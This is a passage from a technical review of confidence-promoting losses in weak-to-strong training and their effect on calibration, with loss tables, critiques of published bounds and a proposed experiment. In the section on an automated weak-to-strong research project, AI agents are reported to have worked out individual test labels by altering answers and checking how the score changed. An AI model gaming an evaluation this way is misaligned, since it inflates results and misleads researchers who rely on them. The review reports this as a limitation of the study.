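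They also propose confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, which applies the reverse loss to the 5% to 30% of weak labels closest to 0.5 and the ordinary loss to the rest. At the optimum, this reverses the order of confidence between the two groups. A label of 0.55 in the low-confidence group leads to a prediction of 1, while a label of 0.9 outside it leads to a prediction of 0.9. The reverse loss pushes predictions only weakly when labels are near 0.5, so real students may stay well short of this optimum, but the reversal could damage discrimination as well as calibration.

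| Loss | Optimum for q = 0.7 | Optimum for q = 0.5 | Can it contradict the weak label? | Depends on the batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, forward or reverse KL | 0.70 | 0.50 | No | No |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.85 or 0.35 | 0.75 or 0.25 | Yes | Yes, through the median |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.925 or 0.175 | 0.875 or 0.125 | Yes | Yes, through the median |
| Entropy penalty, α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | No | No |
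| Entropy penalty, α = 0.75 | 0.97 or 0.10 | 0.94 or 0.06 | For labels from 0.13 to 0.87 | No |
| Squared penalty, α = 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.79 or 0.21 | For labels from 0.44 to 0.56 | No |
| Product target | 1 | No pull | No | No |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 1 | No pull | No | No |
| Symmetric, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.50 | No | No |
| Confidence-adaptive | 1 in the low-confidence group, otherwise 0.70 | No pull | No | No, the cut-off is set before training |

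The fourth column describes each input on its own. A student trained with reverse cross-entropy can still disagree with its supervisor on some inputs, because it gives the same output to inputs it represents similarly, and the majority of their labels, weighted by log-odds, determines that output.

### The theoretical case for a confident student

Yao and colleagues prove that if a student is trained with reverse KL and the functions it can learn form a convex set that includes the truth, its divergence from the truth is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the reverse KL between the two models. This guarantee applies to the log score, so it would limit overconfidence too. Convexity is a strong assumption, and Xu and colleagues note that classifiers with a softmax output typically violate it.

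The paper then extends the guarantee to reverse cross-entropy, with an additional log 2 for yes/no questions. This extension fails in a simple case, when one kind of input is "yes" 70% of the time, the weak label is a calibrated 0.7, and the student can output any constant from 0.001 to 0.999. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student outputs 0.999, but the expected log score is then 2.07, above the stated bound of 0.82. The proof uses the wrong sign for the entropy.

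Xu and colleagues drop the convexity assumption and arrive at a bound of this form, averaged over inputs and training runs:

student's log score ≤ supervisor's log score − reverse cross-entropy + H(f) + ε

The residual ε is zero when the student matches a suitable average of the supervisors that could have produced it. Xu and colleagues read the H(f) term as a reason to want a low-entropy student, and cite the confidence loss as an example. In their summary for lay readers, they say that more confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors.

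But reverse cross-entropy already contains H(f), so the two entropies cancel, leaving minus the reverse KL plus ε. Sharpening the student can increase both of these terms. With the calibrated weak label of 0.7 again, moving the student's report from 0.7 to 0.925 lowers its entropy from 0.611 to 0.266 nats and raises the reverse KL from 0 to 0.154. Without ε, the bound would limit the student's log score to at most 0.457. The actual score is 0.832, so ε must be at least 0.375. Low entropy helps a student whose confidence is justified, but the inequality gives no way to tell whether it is justified.

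Their robustness experiment has a similar limitation. They shrank the labels towards 0.5 while keeping each one on its original side. Accuracy under cross-entropy dropped rapidly, but under reverse cross-entropy it stayed high even when the labels were a thousandth of their original distance from 0.5. Reverse KL was much less robust, although it differs from reverse cross-entropy only by the student's entropy, which suggests that the entropy term accounts for most of the robustness. Shrinking the labels makes them less informative about confidence by construction, so a loss that ignores their scale has an advantage. But if a calibrated supervisor gives a label of 0.52, the student should learn how close that label is to 0.5.

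### What the experiments found

Yao and colleagues trained small models to predict which of two chat responses people or an AI judge preferred, using one dataset about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. They used 4,000 weak labels per dataset, one epoch and three random seeds. With GPT-2 models, training with reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 combinations of dataset and model pair, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia models, the reversed losses gave higher accuracy in only 7 of 12. They attribute this to Pythia supervisors producing less noisy labels, which leaves less room for the reversed losses to improve accuracy.

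They also combined both kinds of cross-entropy with the confidence loss, using GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data. They set α to only 0.2 because their batches of 16 made the hardened predictions unstable. The confidence term raised accuracy slightly, and the reversed version consistently did better than the ordinary one. The two versions differ in sharpness much more than the small α suggests. For a weak label of 0.7 and a hardened prediction of 1, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.76, and the reversed loss is lowest when it predicts 1.

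Xu and colleagues compared five losses on 17 combinations of dataset and model pair. Averaging their accuracies within each dataset gives:

| Dataset (model pairs) | Cross-entropy | Reverse | Confidence loss | Confidence-adaptive | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless (6) | 95.23% | 94.93% | 95.15% | 95.54% | 95.31% |
| HH-RLHF (6) | 67.36% | 68.03% | 67.96% | 68.38% | 68.65% |
| Amazon reviews (3) | 95.93% | 96.33% | 96.40% | 96.77% | 96.63% |
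| ImageNet (2) | 64.19% | 49.65% | 64.88% | 65.87% | 65.07% |

The last three columns have an advantage because they show the best of four to six settings for each loss. Most margins are also small. On the first two datasets, 0.3 points is 12 answers out of 4,000. The exception is reverse cross-entropy, which lost about 15 points on ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes. If the harm in ordinary cross-entropy came from noise in the supervisor's smaller probabilities, reversing the loss should have helped most on ImageNet.

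On the two preference datasets, reverse cross-entropy and the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on the same seven of 12 model pairs: all six on HH-RLHF and one on CAI-Harmless. Sharpening seems to have improved accuracy mainly where the students were wrong about a third of the time, which is also where near-certainty is least justified.

Neither paper reports calibration error for any of these losses. Xu and colleagues report log scores on test data for an experiment on student size and averaging several supervisors, but not for the comparison of losses. Their 14-billion-parameter student, trained with reverse cross-entropy on HH-RLHF labels from a 7-billion-parameter supervisor, was right 69% of the time. If its outputs had reached the optimum of the loss, it would have been overconfident by about 31 percentage points. One epoch of training probably left it some way short of that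 optimum, but we can't tell how far without its output probabilities.

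## What have weak-to-strong experiments measured about calibration?

Researchers have measured how confidence losses change a student's answers, but rarely how they change its probabilities. One group has published calibration errors for weak-to-strong students, but it trained them without a confidence loss. No published study appears to compare calibration with and without the confidence loss, so the evidence on whether the loss harms calibration is indirect.

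### The 2023 benefit, and what would cancel it

Burns and colleagues call their weak labels "typically well-calibrated", but this describes the supervisor. For the students, they report accuracy, performance gap recovered (PGR) and agreement with the supervisor, but no calibration error. A student trained with the confidence loss may not inherit the supervisor's calibration, because that loss discourages the student from copying the supervisor.

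The experiments come closest to scoring the students' probabilities when they check how well students imitate the supervisor's errors. Larger students repeated fewer of those errors, and the trend held when the experiments used cross-entropy instead of counting answers. But this check compares the student with its supervisor, so it doesn't measure how confident the student is on the questions it gets wrong itself.

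The accuracy results from these experiments show how large a benefit any harm to calibration has to be weighed against. For the largest gap between the models, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling model 90%, that raises the student's accuracy from 75% to 86%. Suppose each student gives the same confidence to all its answers. A calibrated student with 75% accuracy has a log score of 0.56, where lower is better. If the student with 86% accuracy is overconfident, it does worse than that only when its confidence is above 0.98, which is 12 percentage points too high. At a confidence of 0.925, its log score is 0.43, so by this measure the accuracy gain can outweigh a lot of overconfidence.

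A small accuracy gain offsets much less overconfidence. If accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, a confidence of 0.87 is enough to cancel the improvement. Overconfidence therefore matters most where the confidence loss adds little accuracy. Burns and colleagues found many such cases, especially when student and supervisor were close in size.

The confidence loss also made the stopping point less important for accuracy. Using true labels to decide when to stop added about 15 percentage points to PGR with plain finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. A developer could therefore train for longer without losing much accuracy. Longer training would probably also bring the student's outputs closer to the extreme values that minimize the loss, and none of the reported metrics would measure that change.

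### A bound on how far calibration can drift

The most direct study of this question is the paper by Yao and colleagues that gave the calibration bound mentioned earlier. Its two theorems about classification both depend on d, the average KL divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's. Plain finetuning minimizes d.

The first theorem, on generalization, bounds the difference between the student's and the supervisor's divergence from the truth by a constant times √d. From this, Yao and colleagues conclude that the training objective itself probably limits the gains from weak-to-strong training.

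The second theorem is the calibration bound. For yes/no questions, it puts the student's ECE within √(1 − e^(−d)) of the supervisor's.

Yao and colleagues state it for the marginal calibration error, which sums the gaps for both classes and is twice the ECE, so their version has a factor of 2 in front of the root.

The bound is loose even for close imitation. At a disagreement of 0.01 nats, it still allows ECE to change by up to 0.10. The table gives the limits for several departures from a weak label of 0.7, along with the limits from Pinsker's inequality, √(d/2), which are tighter at these distances.

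| Student's report | Disagreement d (nats) | Limit in the theorem | Limit from Pinsker | Actual change in report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.0002 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 0.76 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.85 | 0.072 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.925 | 0.221 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.225 |

The bound limits both how far the student's ECE can rise above the supervisor's and how far it can fall below it. If a supervisor has an ECE of 0.15 and the disagreement is 0.01 nats, the student's ECE can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. A student needs some disagreement to become better calibrated than a badly calibrated supervisor, just as it needs some to become more accurate.

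A more serious problem is that the theorem is false as the preprint states it. Its definition of calibration groups inputs by the prediction they receive, and the student can group them differently from its supervisor. Suppose the answer is always "yes" for one kind of question and always "no" for another, and the two kinds are equally common. A supervisor that cannot tell them apart gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both and is perfectly calibrated. A student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 for the first kind and 0.49 for the second answers every question correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.51, so its ECE is 0.49. The student and supervisor disagree by only 0.0002 nats, and for that much disagreement the theorem limits the change in ECE to 0.014.

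The bound holds if one compares the two models on the same fixed groups of inputs, as the table does by including only inputs with a weak label of 0.7. The general version fails when the student separates cases that the supervisor treats alike, which is often how a student outperforms its supervisor. A student can therefore imitate its supervisor closely without inheriting its calibration.

### Calibration error in Pythia and GPT-2 students

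Yao and colleagues also measured ECE. They used CAI-Harmless, a dataset where the model predicts which of two responses to a prompt is the preferred, more harmless one. They drew three random sets of 4,000 examples: one with true labels for finetuning the supervisors and ceiling models, one for the supervisors to label, and one for testing. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model scored both responses, and its probability was the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. The students trained for one epoch on soft labels, using ordinary KL divergence without a confidence term.

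Larger students tended to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). For a given student, ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor got larger. Yao and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which small supervisors may provide better calibrated labels, while large ones disagree less with their students. The smallest Pythia model had the lowest accuracy of its family but also the best ECE.

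This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't really test it against the theorem, because the theorem's bound is so loose that almost any curve would be consistent with it. Even if the theorem held, a student whose ECE was 5 points above its supervisor's would contradict the bound only if the disagreement was below about 0.0025 nats.

In a second experiment, the smallest model of each family supervised the larger ones for more epochs. The students' accuracy and ECE both fell towards the supervisor's, so their calibration improved but their accuracy got worse. GPT-2-XL dropped below the 90.95% accuracy of the small GPT-2 model that labeled its data. A developer who looked only at ECE would have preferred the students that copied more of their supervisor's mistakes.

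It is hard to tell from these results whether a confidence term would have helped or harmed calibration, because ECE does not show whether the large students were overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by also reporting average confidence minus accuracy, a measure from psychology that is positive for overconfidence. The models in that study became more overconfident by this measure as one of the tasks got harder.

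CAI-Harmless is also an easy dataset, which limits how overconfident a model can be. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the model's error rate. After finetuning on true labels, Pythia-70M was right 92.45% of the time and had an ECE of 0.049, and the smallest GPT-2 was right 90.95% of the time and had an ECE of 0.042. Overconfidence could have contributed at most 0.076 and 0.091, respectively. A student with 95% accuracy could be overconfident by at most 5 points, however strongly the loss promoted confidence. On HH-RLHF, the students in Xu and colleagues' comparison of losses were right about two thirds of the time, so they could be overconfident by more than 30 points.

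A higher ECE also does not mean that a model's probabilities are worse overall. Xu and colleagues split test log scores on Amazon reviews into bias and variance, and found that larger students scored better mainly because bias fell. Averaging the predictions of several supervisors, each finetuned on separate data, improved the log score further, mainly by reducing variance. These results do not contradict the finding that ECE rises with student size, because the datasets differ and better discrimination can outweigh worse calibration in the log score. These experiments did not isolate the effect of a confidence term either.

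### How much overconfidence comes from ordinary training?

A student trained with the confidence loss may be overconfident for reasons unrelated to that loss, since classifiers trained with plain cross-entropy are often overconfident too. The relevant measure is therefore how much more overconfident the student is than one trained with plain cross-entropy.

Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026) describe why this happens in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*. Cross-entropy with ordinary labels pushes every prediction towards the given label, even when the input is ambiguous or mislabeled. A network that fits its training data well therefore becomes very confident on all of it, and often on new data too. They instead trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning, rewarding each step that raised the probability of the label. On ten benchmarks, including one with noisy human labels, this gave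 a better balance between accuracy and calibration than standard training.

In the idealized case, both methods have the same optimal prediction, the true probability, and differ only in how training approaches it.

The results do not transfer directly to weak-to-strong students. Kallel and colleagues ran one of their comparisons for 1,000 epochs, while weak-to-strong experiments usually stop after one to three. The type of label matters even more, because a model that memorizes its labels ends up at a probability of 1 for a hard label of "yes" but 0.7 for a soft label of 0.7. This may be why longer training lowered ECE for Yao and colleagues, though it often raises ECE elsewhere. The weak supervisor is itself finetuned on hard labels, and its soft labels can pass any resulting overconfidence on to the student.

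Label noise can also make a student underconfident. In the earlier example of randomly flipped labels, a student that was always right had a confidence of only 0.7. If such a student trains on hard labels for long enough to memorize them, its confidence on new inputs can be much higher. Which effect is stronger depends on the length of training and the capacity of the model, so one has to measure the plain student's calibration to know whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

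Measuring calibration requires true labels. Suppose a student is right 90% of the time, always reports 0.90 confidence, and is tested against labels of which a random 30% are wrong. It agrees with the label in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases, so it appears overconfident by 24 points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026), which studies more efficient ways of training, hypothesizes that finetuning on little data can worsen calibration when confidence grows faster than accuracy. Weak-to-strong finetuning is short and often uses only a few thousand examples, so this could affect students trained with or without a confidence-promoting loss.

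The baseline matters because a student can be overconfident even without the confidence loss. Suppose a plain student is right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 0.80, and a student trained with the confidence loss is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 0.94. The plain student is overconfident by 5 points and the other by 8, so the confidence loss accounts for only 3 of those 8 points.

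### Two later tests that scored only the answers or their ranking

EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They ran it on 25 datasets and set aside four on which every model scored almost perfectly. With α = 0.5, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the other 21. A one-sided t-test gave p = 0.135 and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.079. They regard this as weak evidence that the loss helps on a typical dataset.

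The win count looks more favorable than those tests. If the two loss functions were equally good, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen about 1.3% of the time. The other tests account for the size of the differences, so their weaker results imply that the differences in the five cases where the term lost were mostly larger than in a typical win. The term seems to help a little in most cases and do more damage in a few. EleutherAI also note that their models are in the size range where Burns and colleagues had seen little effect.

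They measured performance by ROC AUC, which here measures how well the student's probability of "yes" ranks true "yes" cases above "no" cases. They calculated PGR from AUC instead of accuracy, and used AUC on held-out weak labels to choose when to stop training. If the confidence loss had moved all the student's probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 without changing their order, the results would have been identical.

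The same is true of the "confidence-window" loss they also tried, which works in roughly the opposite direction. It is ordinary cross-entropy, except that training skips examples on which the student is already more confident than a threshold, set at the median confidence of the weak labels. This should hold back the most extreme predictions. The loss was not convincingly better than cross-entropy by ROC AUC, but it might well have been better calibrated.

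In a much larger search at Anthropic in 2026, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to invent better training methods for a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

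Of the five methods that Wen and colleagues explain in detail, the one with the highest score, 0.93, explicitly rewards confidence. It first finetunes the student on a selection of weak labels. It then makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves in the direction that increases

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability that the first response is better, and p′ is the same probability after the responses are swapped. The first factor is 1 when the student ranks the same response higher in either order, and the second is 1 when p is 0 or 1. A consistent student with p = 0.7 scores 0.4, and one with p = 0.99 scores 0.98. This stage uses no labels of any kind, so certainty scores as high on a wrong answer as on a right one, and the student reaches the optimum by being completely certain about every pair.

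The method finally combines 16 such students by averaging their log-odds, after dropping the most extreme 15% on each side, and counts anything above 0.5 as a preference for the first response. PGR depends only on these preferences. Another of the five methods, with a PGR of 0.62, moves the labels of hard-to-learn examples towards 0.5, which makes part of the training target less confident. The two PGR scores don't show which method gives better probabilities.

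The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some worked out individual test labels by altering one answer and checking whether the PGR changed. Wen and colleagues say that their test set was in effect a validation set. The best method still transferred to mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used in their search. A different method, tried on the production model Claude Sonnet 4, gave a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise.

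The bigger concern for calibration is that the agents spent 800 hours searching for methods with a high PGR, which did not penalize overconfidence. The evaluation server had the true labels, so it could also have returned a log score. Those scores would have shown which of the successful methods had damaged the student's probabilities, and the agents might have found methods that did well on both measures.

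### The missing experiment

A direct test would train students that differ only in the confidence term and score their probabilities against true labels. The capability gap between supervisor and student should be large enough for the term to make a real difference to accuracy. Students should often be wrong on at least one dataset, such as HH-RLHF, because an easy dataset leaves little room for overconfidence. At least one dataset should also have classes of unequal size, where the median threshold can shift the probabilities most.

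| Student | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Soft weak labels, α = 0 | Baseline to subtract |
| Hardened weak labels, α = 0 | Effect of sharp labels alone |
| α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Effect of increasing the confidence weight |
| α = 0.75 with a fixed threshold of 0.5 | Effect of the batch median |
| Plain student, sharpened afterwards with one temperature | Effect of rescaling alone |
| Ceiling model trained on true labels | Overconfidence from finetuning without weak labels |

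The results for each student should include average confidence minus accuracy, ECE, log score and the AUROC of confidence, over several random seeds. A confident student may be both more accurate and more overconfident, so the log score is needed to judge whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the added overconfidence.

The sharpened plain student is a useful control when its temperature is chosen so that its average confidence equals that of a student trained with the confidence loss. If the two also have similar accuracy and log scores, the loss has done little more than rescale the probabilities. If the student trained with the confidence loss has a lower AUROC, the loss has also made confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and no single temperature can undo that.

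The results should also be split by whether the student agrees with its supervisor. In the earlier example with independent errors, the two disagree on 38% of questions, and on those the student's confidence is 0.825 but its accuracy is only 63%. A test set of 4,000 questions would include about 1,520 disagreements, giving a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for the student's accuracy on them. That is small enough to detect even a quarter of the 19-point overconfidence.

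Most of this would take very little work. Xu and colleagues compared losses using students trained with and without the confidence loss, and computing each student's accuracy required its output on every test question. Anyone who still has those outputs could calculate the calibration errors without training another model.

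## What happens when models train on their own confident outputs?

A weak-to-strong student can label data for another student, or for a fresh copy of itself. If every student in the chain trains with the confidence loss, each one learns from labels the previous one already sharpened. Two or three steps can then bring the reported probabilities close to certainty without any gain in accuracy.

### How confidence compounds

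In the earlier example, the inputs have a calibrated weak label of 0.7, so 70% of them are "yes". With α = 0.75 and a hardened prediction of 1, the first student's target is 0.925. If the student fits that target and its output is used as the next soft label, the second student's target is 0.25 × 0.925 + 0.75 = 0.981. Repeating the process gives the third student a target of 0.995. The target's distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of four at each step.

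| Model | Report | Overconfidence at 70% accuracy | Log score | Weight of the original weak label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.700 | 0 points | 0.61 | 100% |
| First student | 0.925 | 22.5 points | 0.83 | 25% |
| Second student | 0.981 | 28.1 points | 1.21 | 6% |
| Third student | 0.995 | 29.5 points | 1.61 | 1.6% |

Overconfidence levels off because it can't exceed 30 points here, but the log score keeps getting worse. On the 30% of inputs where the true answer is "no", each step divides the probability of that answer by four, which worsens the average log score by up to 0.3 × ln 4 = 0.42 nats.

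A chain of n students, each with confidence weight α, has the same optimum as a single student with weight 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Two students at α = 0.5 therefore end up at 0.925, the same as one student at α = 0.75. Three students at α = 0.75 are equivalent to one at α = 0.984, which hardly uses the weak label.

This arithmetic assumes each student fits its target completely. If each student moves only halfway from its label to its target, the reported confidences are 0.81, 0.88 and 0.93, so the third student reaches about the confidence that the first would have reached by fitting its target completely.

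It also assumes that the prediction hardens to 1 every time. With the batch median as the threshold, the earlier input at the 60th percentile hardens to 1 only about 87% of the time. If it stays at that percentile, its reported probability rises to 0.83, 0.86 and then 0.87, where it stops regardless of the weak label. By then, the reported probability reflects how often the input lands in the top half of a batch rather than how likely "yes" is.

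The result also depends on whether the labels are hard or soft. If students harden their labels before passing them on, the next target is immediately 1, whatever the value of α. If they pass on soft labels and train with plain cross-entropy, a student that fits a target of 0.7 passes on 0.7, so confidence doesn't increase along the chain.

Accuracy may rise along the chain, which would justify some of the added confidence. But the three students would be calibrated on these inputs only if they were right 92.5%, 98.1% and 99.5% of the time, respectively.

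Inputs that harden to the same answer stay in the same order of confidence, but no single temperature exactly reverses the sharpening. After three students, weak labels of 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.995 and 0.998. A temperature of about 6.3 returns the first to 0.7 but brings the second to 0.74 instead of 0.9.

### Chains in use

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles, using a small model to supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next, with two intermediate sizes before the largest student. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between supervisor and student grew, whereas it flattened out without the intermediate steps. In preliminary runs, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the preference comparisons. Each chess label was just the supervising model's preferred move, with no probability attached. The next model was therefore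 trained on barely preferred moves as if they were certain, so this kind of chain can raise confidence even without a confidence loss.

EleutherAI kept the model size fixed and called the method strong-to-strong training. The first student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. They hoped that even a copy that imitated these labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of relabeling brought no consistent improvement. If each student had reached the optimum of its loss with their default α of 0.5, a weak label of 0.7 would have become 0.85, then 0.925, then 0.963. ROC AUC would not have measured this increase in confidence. EleutherAI also suggest that after many rounds a student might converge to whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

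*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another chain with a confidence term. It uses five existing video quality models as weak supervisors for a larger student based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The student compares two videos and chooses one of five ratings, from "superior" to "inferior". It then becomes the teacher for a second stage of training, and the resulting model becomes the teacher for a third.

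Their confidence loss is an entropy penalty with an adaptive weight. After a warm-up, the weight shifts towards whichever is larger, the student's entropy or its cross-entropy against the label. If the entropy is larger by 0.1 nats, the penalty gets 73% of the weight. If the student confidently contradicts its labels, the cross-entropy is larger and gets more of the weight. That seems to work against the stated aim of reinforcing confident predictions that differ from the weak labels.

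On familiar kinds of video, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.857 after the first stage to 0.865 after the third. This chain also had some outside information, because Cao and colleagues degraded videos artificially and so knew which version was worse. For the next stage, they selected pairs that the student had ranked wrongly. Sharpening could affect a video's final score, which depends on the probabilities of the five ratings, but correlations do not measure how well calibrated those probabilities are.

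### Five rounds of self-training, with confidence measured

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measures how repeated self-training affects a model's confidence, using a loop with no supervisor and no confidence loss. The language model Qwen3-1.7B answers 3,000 factual questions and then trains on its own answers for two epochs. The resulting model answers the same questions again, and the loop runs for five rounds. The researchers tested every model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. They ran the main variants with three random seeds.

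Ordinary ECE would have been misleading. The starting model was right 57% of the time with an average confidence of 96%, so anything that made it less confident would have lowered its ECE of 0.391. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the starting model first, using the true answers to half of the test questions to fit a temperature. After five rounds of training, they applied the same temperature to the resulting model and calculated its average confidence minus its accuracy on the other half. This difference, which they call calibration drift, measures how far the scale of the confidences has moved. They measured discrimination separately with AUROC.

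After five rounds of the standard loop, accuracy (57.3% to 56.7%) and AUROC (0.711 to 0.704) had barely changed, but the model had become about 5 points overconfident relative to its calibrated start (drift of +0.049). Accuracy also fell from 87% to 80% among the fifth of questions with the highest confidence, which rescaling the confidences would not fix.

Self-training does not have to sharpen a model. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, that answer makes up 60% of a large sample of its outputs, so on average training on the sample has no reason to change the probability. A chain of plain soft-label students stays at 0.7 for the same reason. Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two features of their loop:

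- **Repetition.** The model trained twice on a single sampled answer to each question, which pulled it towards that answer and away from its full distribution.
- **Truncated sampling.** The sampler discarded unlikely words (a setting known as top-p). Whenever one word had a probability of at least 95%, the sampler always chose it. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds.

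In the standard loop, the model's output entropy fell by about 20% per round. Sampling without truncation reduced the drop to 14%, and training on each answer only once reduced it to 6%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, though that result comes from a single seed. The confidence loss resembles an extreme form of truncation, because hardening discards every answer except the favored one.

They then tested four remedies from research on model collapse, the gradual narrowing of models that train on generated text. Truncated cross-entropy excludes words from the loss if the model already gives them a probability above 0.9. An entropy bonus rewards uncertainty, the opposite of the entropy penalty. Focal loss gives less weight to words the model already predicts confidently. The fourth remedy replaces half of the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers. Accuracy after five rounds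 was between 56% and 57% with each remedy.

| Training | AUROC | Drift | ECE, original temperature | ECE, new temperature without labels | ECE, new temperature with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Half the answers, two epochs | 0.721 | −0.003 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| All answers, one epoch | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
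| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| Two untruncated samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |

No remedy improved both the scale of the model's confidence and its discrimination. The entropy bonus, truncated cross-entropy and a single epoch kept the scale roughly right but did not clearly improve discrimination. Focal loss and two samples per question improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. Three seeds were too few to tell whether focal loss did more than training less would have. In a test with one seed, keeping the more confident half of the answers produced a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. Methods that select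 weak labels by the student's confidence may therefore risk similar drift.

The label-free recalibration chooses a new temperature each round so that the model's average entropy on the test questions matches that of the calibrated starting model. It cut the focal loss's ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 achieved by a temperature fitted on true labels. Focal loss also kept its advantage in discrimination after recalibration, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699 for the standard loop. Recalibration barely changed the standard loop's ECE, so the evidence that it works comes mainly from the remedies that had made the model underconfident. Recalibration also lowered ECE in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.247 at the original temperature to 0.057 after training on reference answers alone, and from 0.225 to 0.075 with half reference answers.

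This recalibration is harder to use on a weak-to-strong student, partly because the starting temperature was set using true labels and only the later adjustments were label-free. Matching the old entropy also assumes that the model should be as uncertain as before, which is reasonable when accuracy has hardly changed. But a successful weak-to-strong student is more accurate than its supervisor, so restoring the supervisor's level of uncertainty could leave the student underconfident.

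### Confidence as the whole objective

Some methods use no labels and optimize only confidence. One of them, test-time prompt tuning, adapts CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. For each test image, the method generates many altered copies and keeps the ones that CLIP classifies confidently. It then adjusts the text prompt to reduce the entropy of CLIP's average prediction across those copies.

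In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that tuning prompts at test time by minimizing entropy raised accuracy across ten datasets from 63.4% to 64.6%, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.047 to 0.117. ECE rose on nine of the ten datasets. On satellite images, accuracy rose from 41% to 42% while ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.215. The accuracy gain did not depend on minimizing entropy. When they instead trained the prediction for the original image to match an average over altered copies of it, accuracy reached 65.7% and ECE fell to 0.037.

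*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of sharpening from the effect of changed answers. On a set of difficult images, prompt tuning left the predicted class unchanged for 83% of them. Accuracy on those images therefore could not change, but average confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5. This is the closest measured counterpart to the compounding example, where the answers stay fixed and only the probabilities move. Across four variants of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 59.8% and ECE from 0.050 to 0.121.

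Jiang and colleagues also found a case where sharpening improved calibration. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, CLIP was right more often than its confidence implied. Another adaptation method raised CLIP's confidence and cut ECE from 0.051 to 0.017. When they restored the original entropy of each sharpened prediction, ECE rose to 0.054.

Reinforcement learning can reward a language model's certainty in a similar way. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used low entropy as the only reward in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 76% to 82% on one set of mathematics problems and from 11% to 27% on a harder one. Rewarding only the correct answer format gave 77% and 16%, so some of the gain came from better formatting. Confidence and accuracy rose together during training, but the gap between them could still have grown.

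van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, did measure ECE. The starting model writes ten answers to each question, and training treats the more confident answers as preferred. They compared two algorithms: PPO, which first trains a reward model on these preferences, and DPO, which trains the language model on them directly.

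| Model and test | Algorithm | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, school science | PPO | 97.0% → 97.0% | 0.161 → 0.051 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school science | DPO | 97.0% → 97.1% | 0.161 → 0.188 |
| Gemma 2 2B, word problems | PPO | 85.6% → 88.1% | 0.122 → 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B, word problems | DPO | 85.6% → 84.7% | 0.122 → 0.174 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, word problems | PPO | 53.7% → 58.6% | 0.429 → 0.419 |
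| Qwen 2.5 7B, word problems | DPO | 53.7% → 50.7% | 0.429 → 0.382 |

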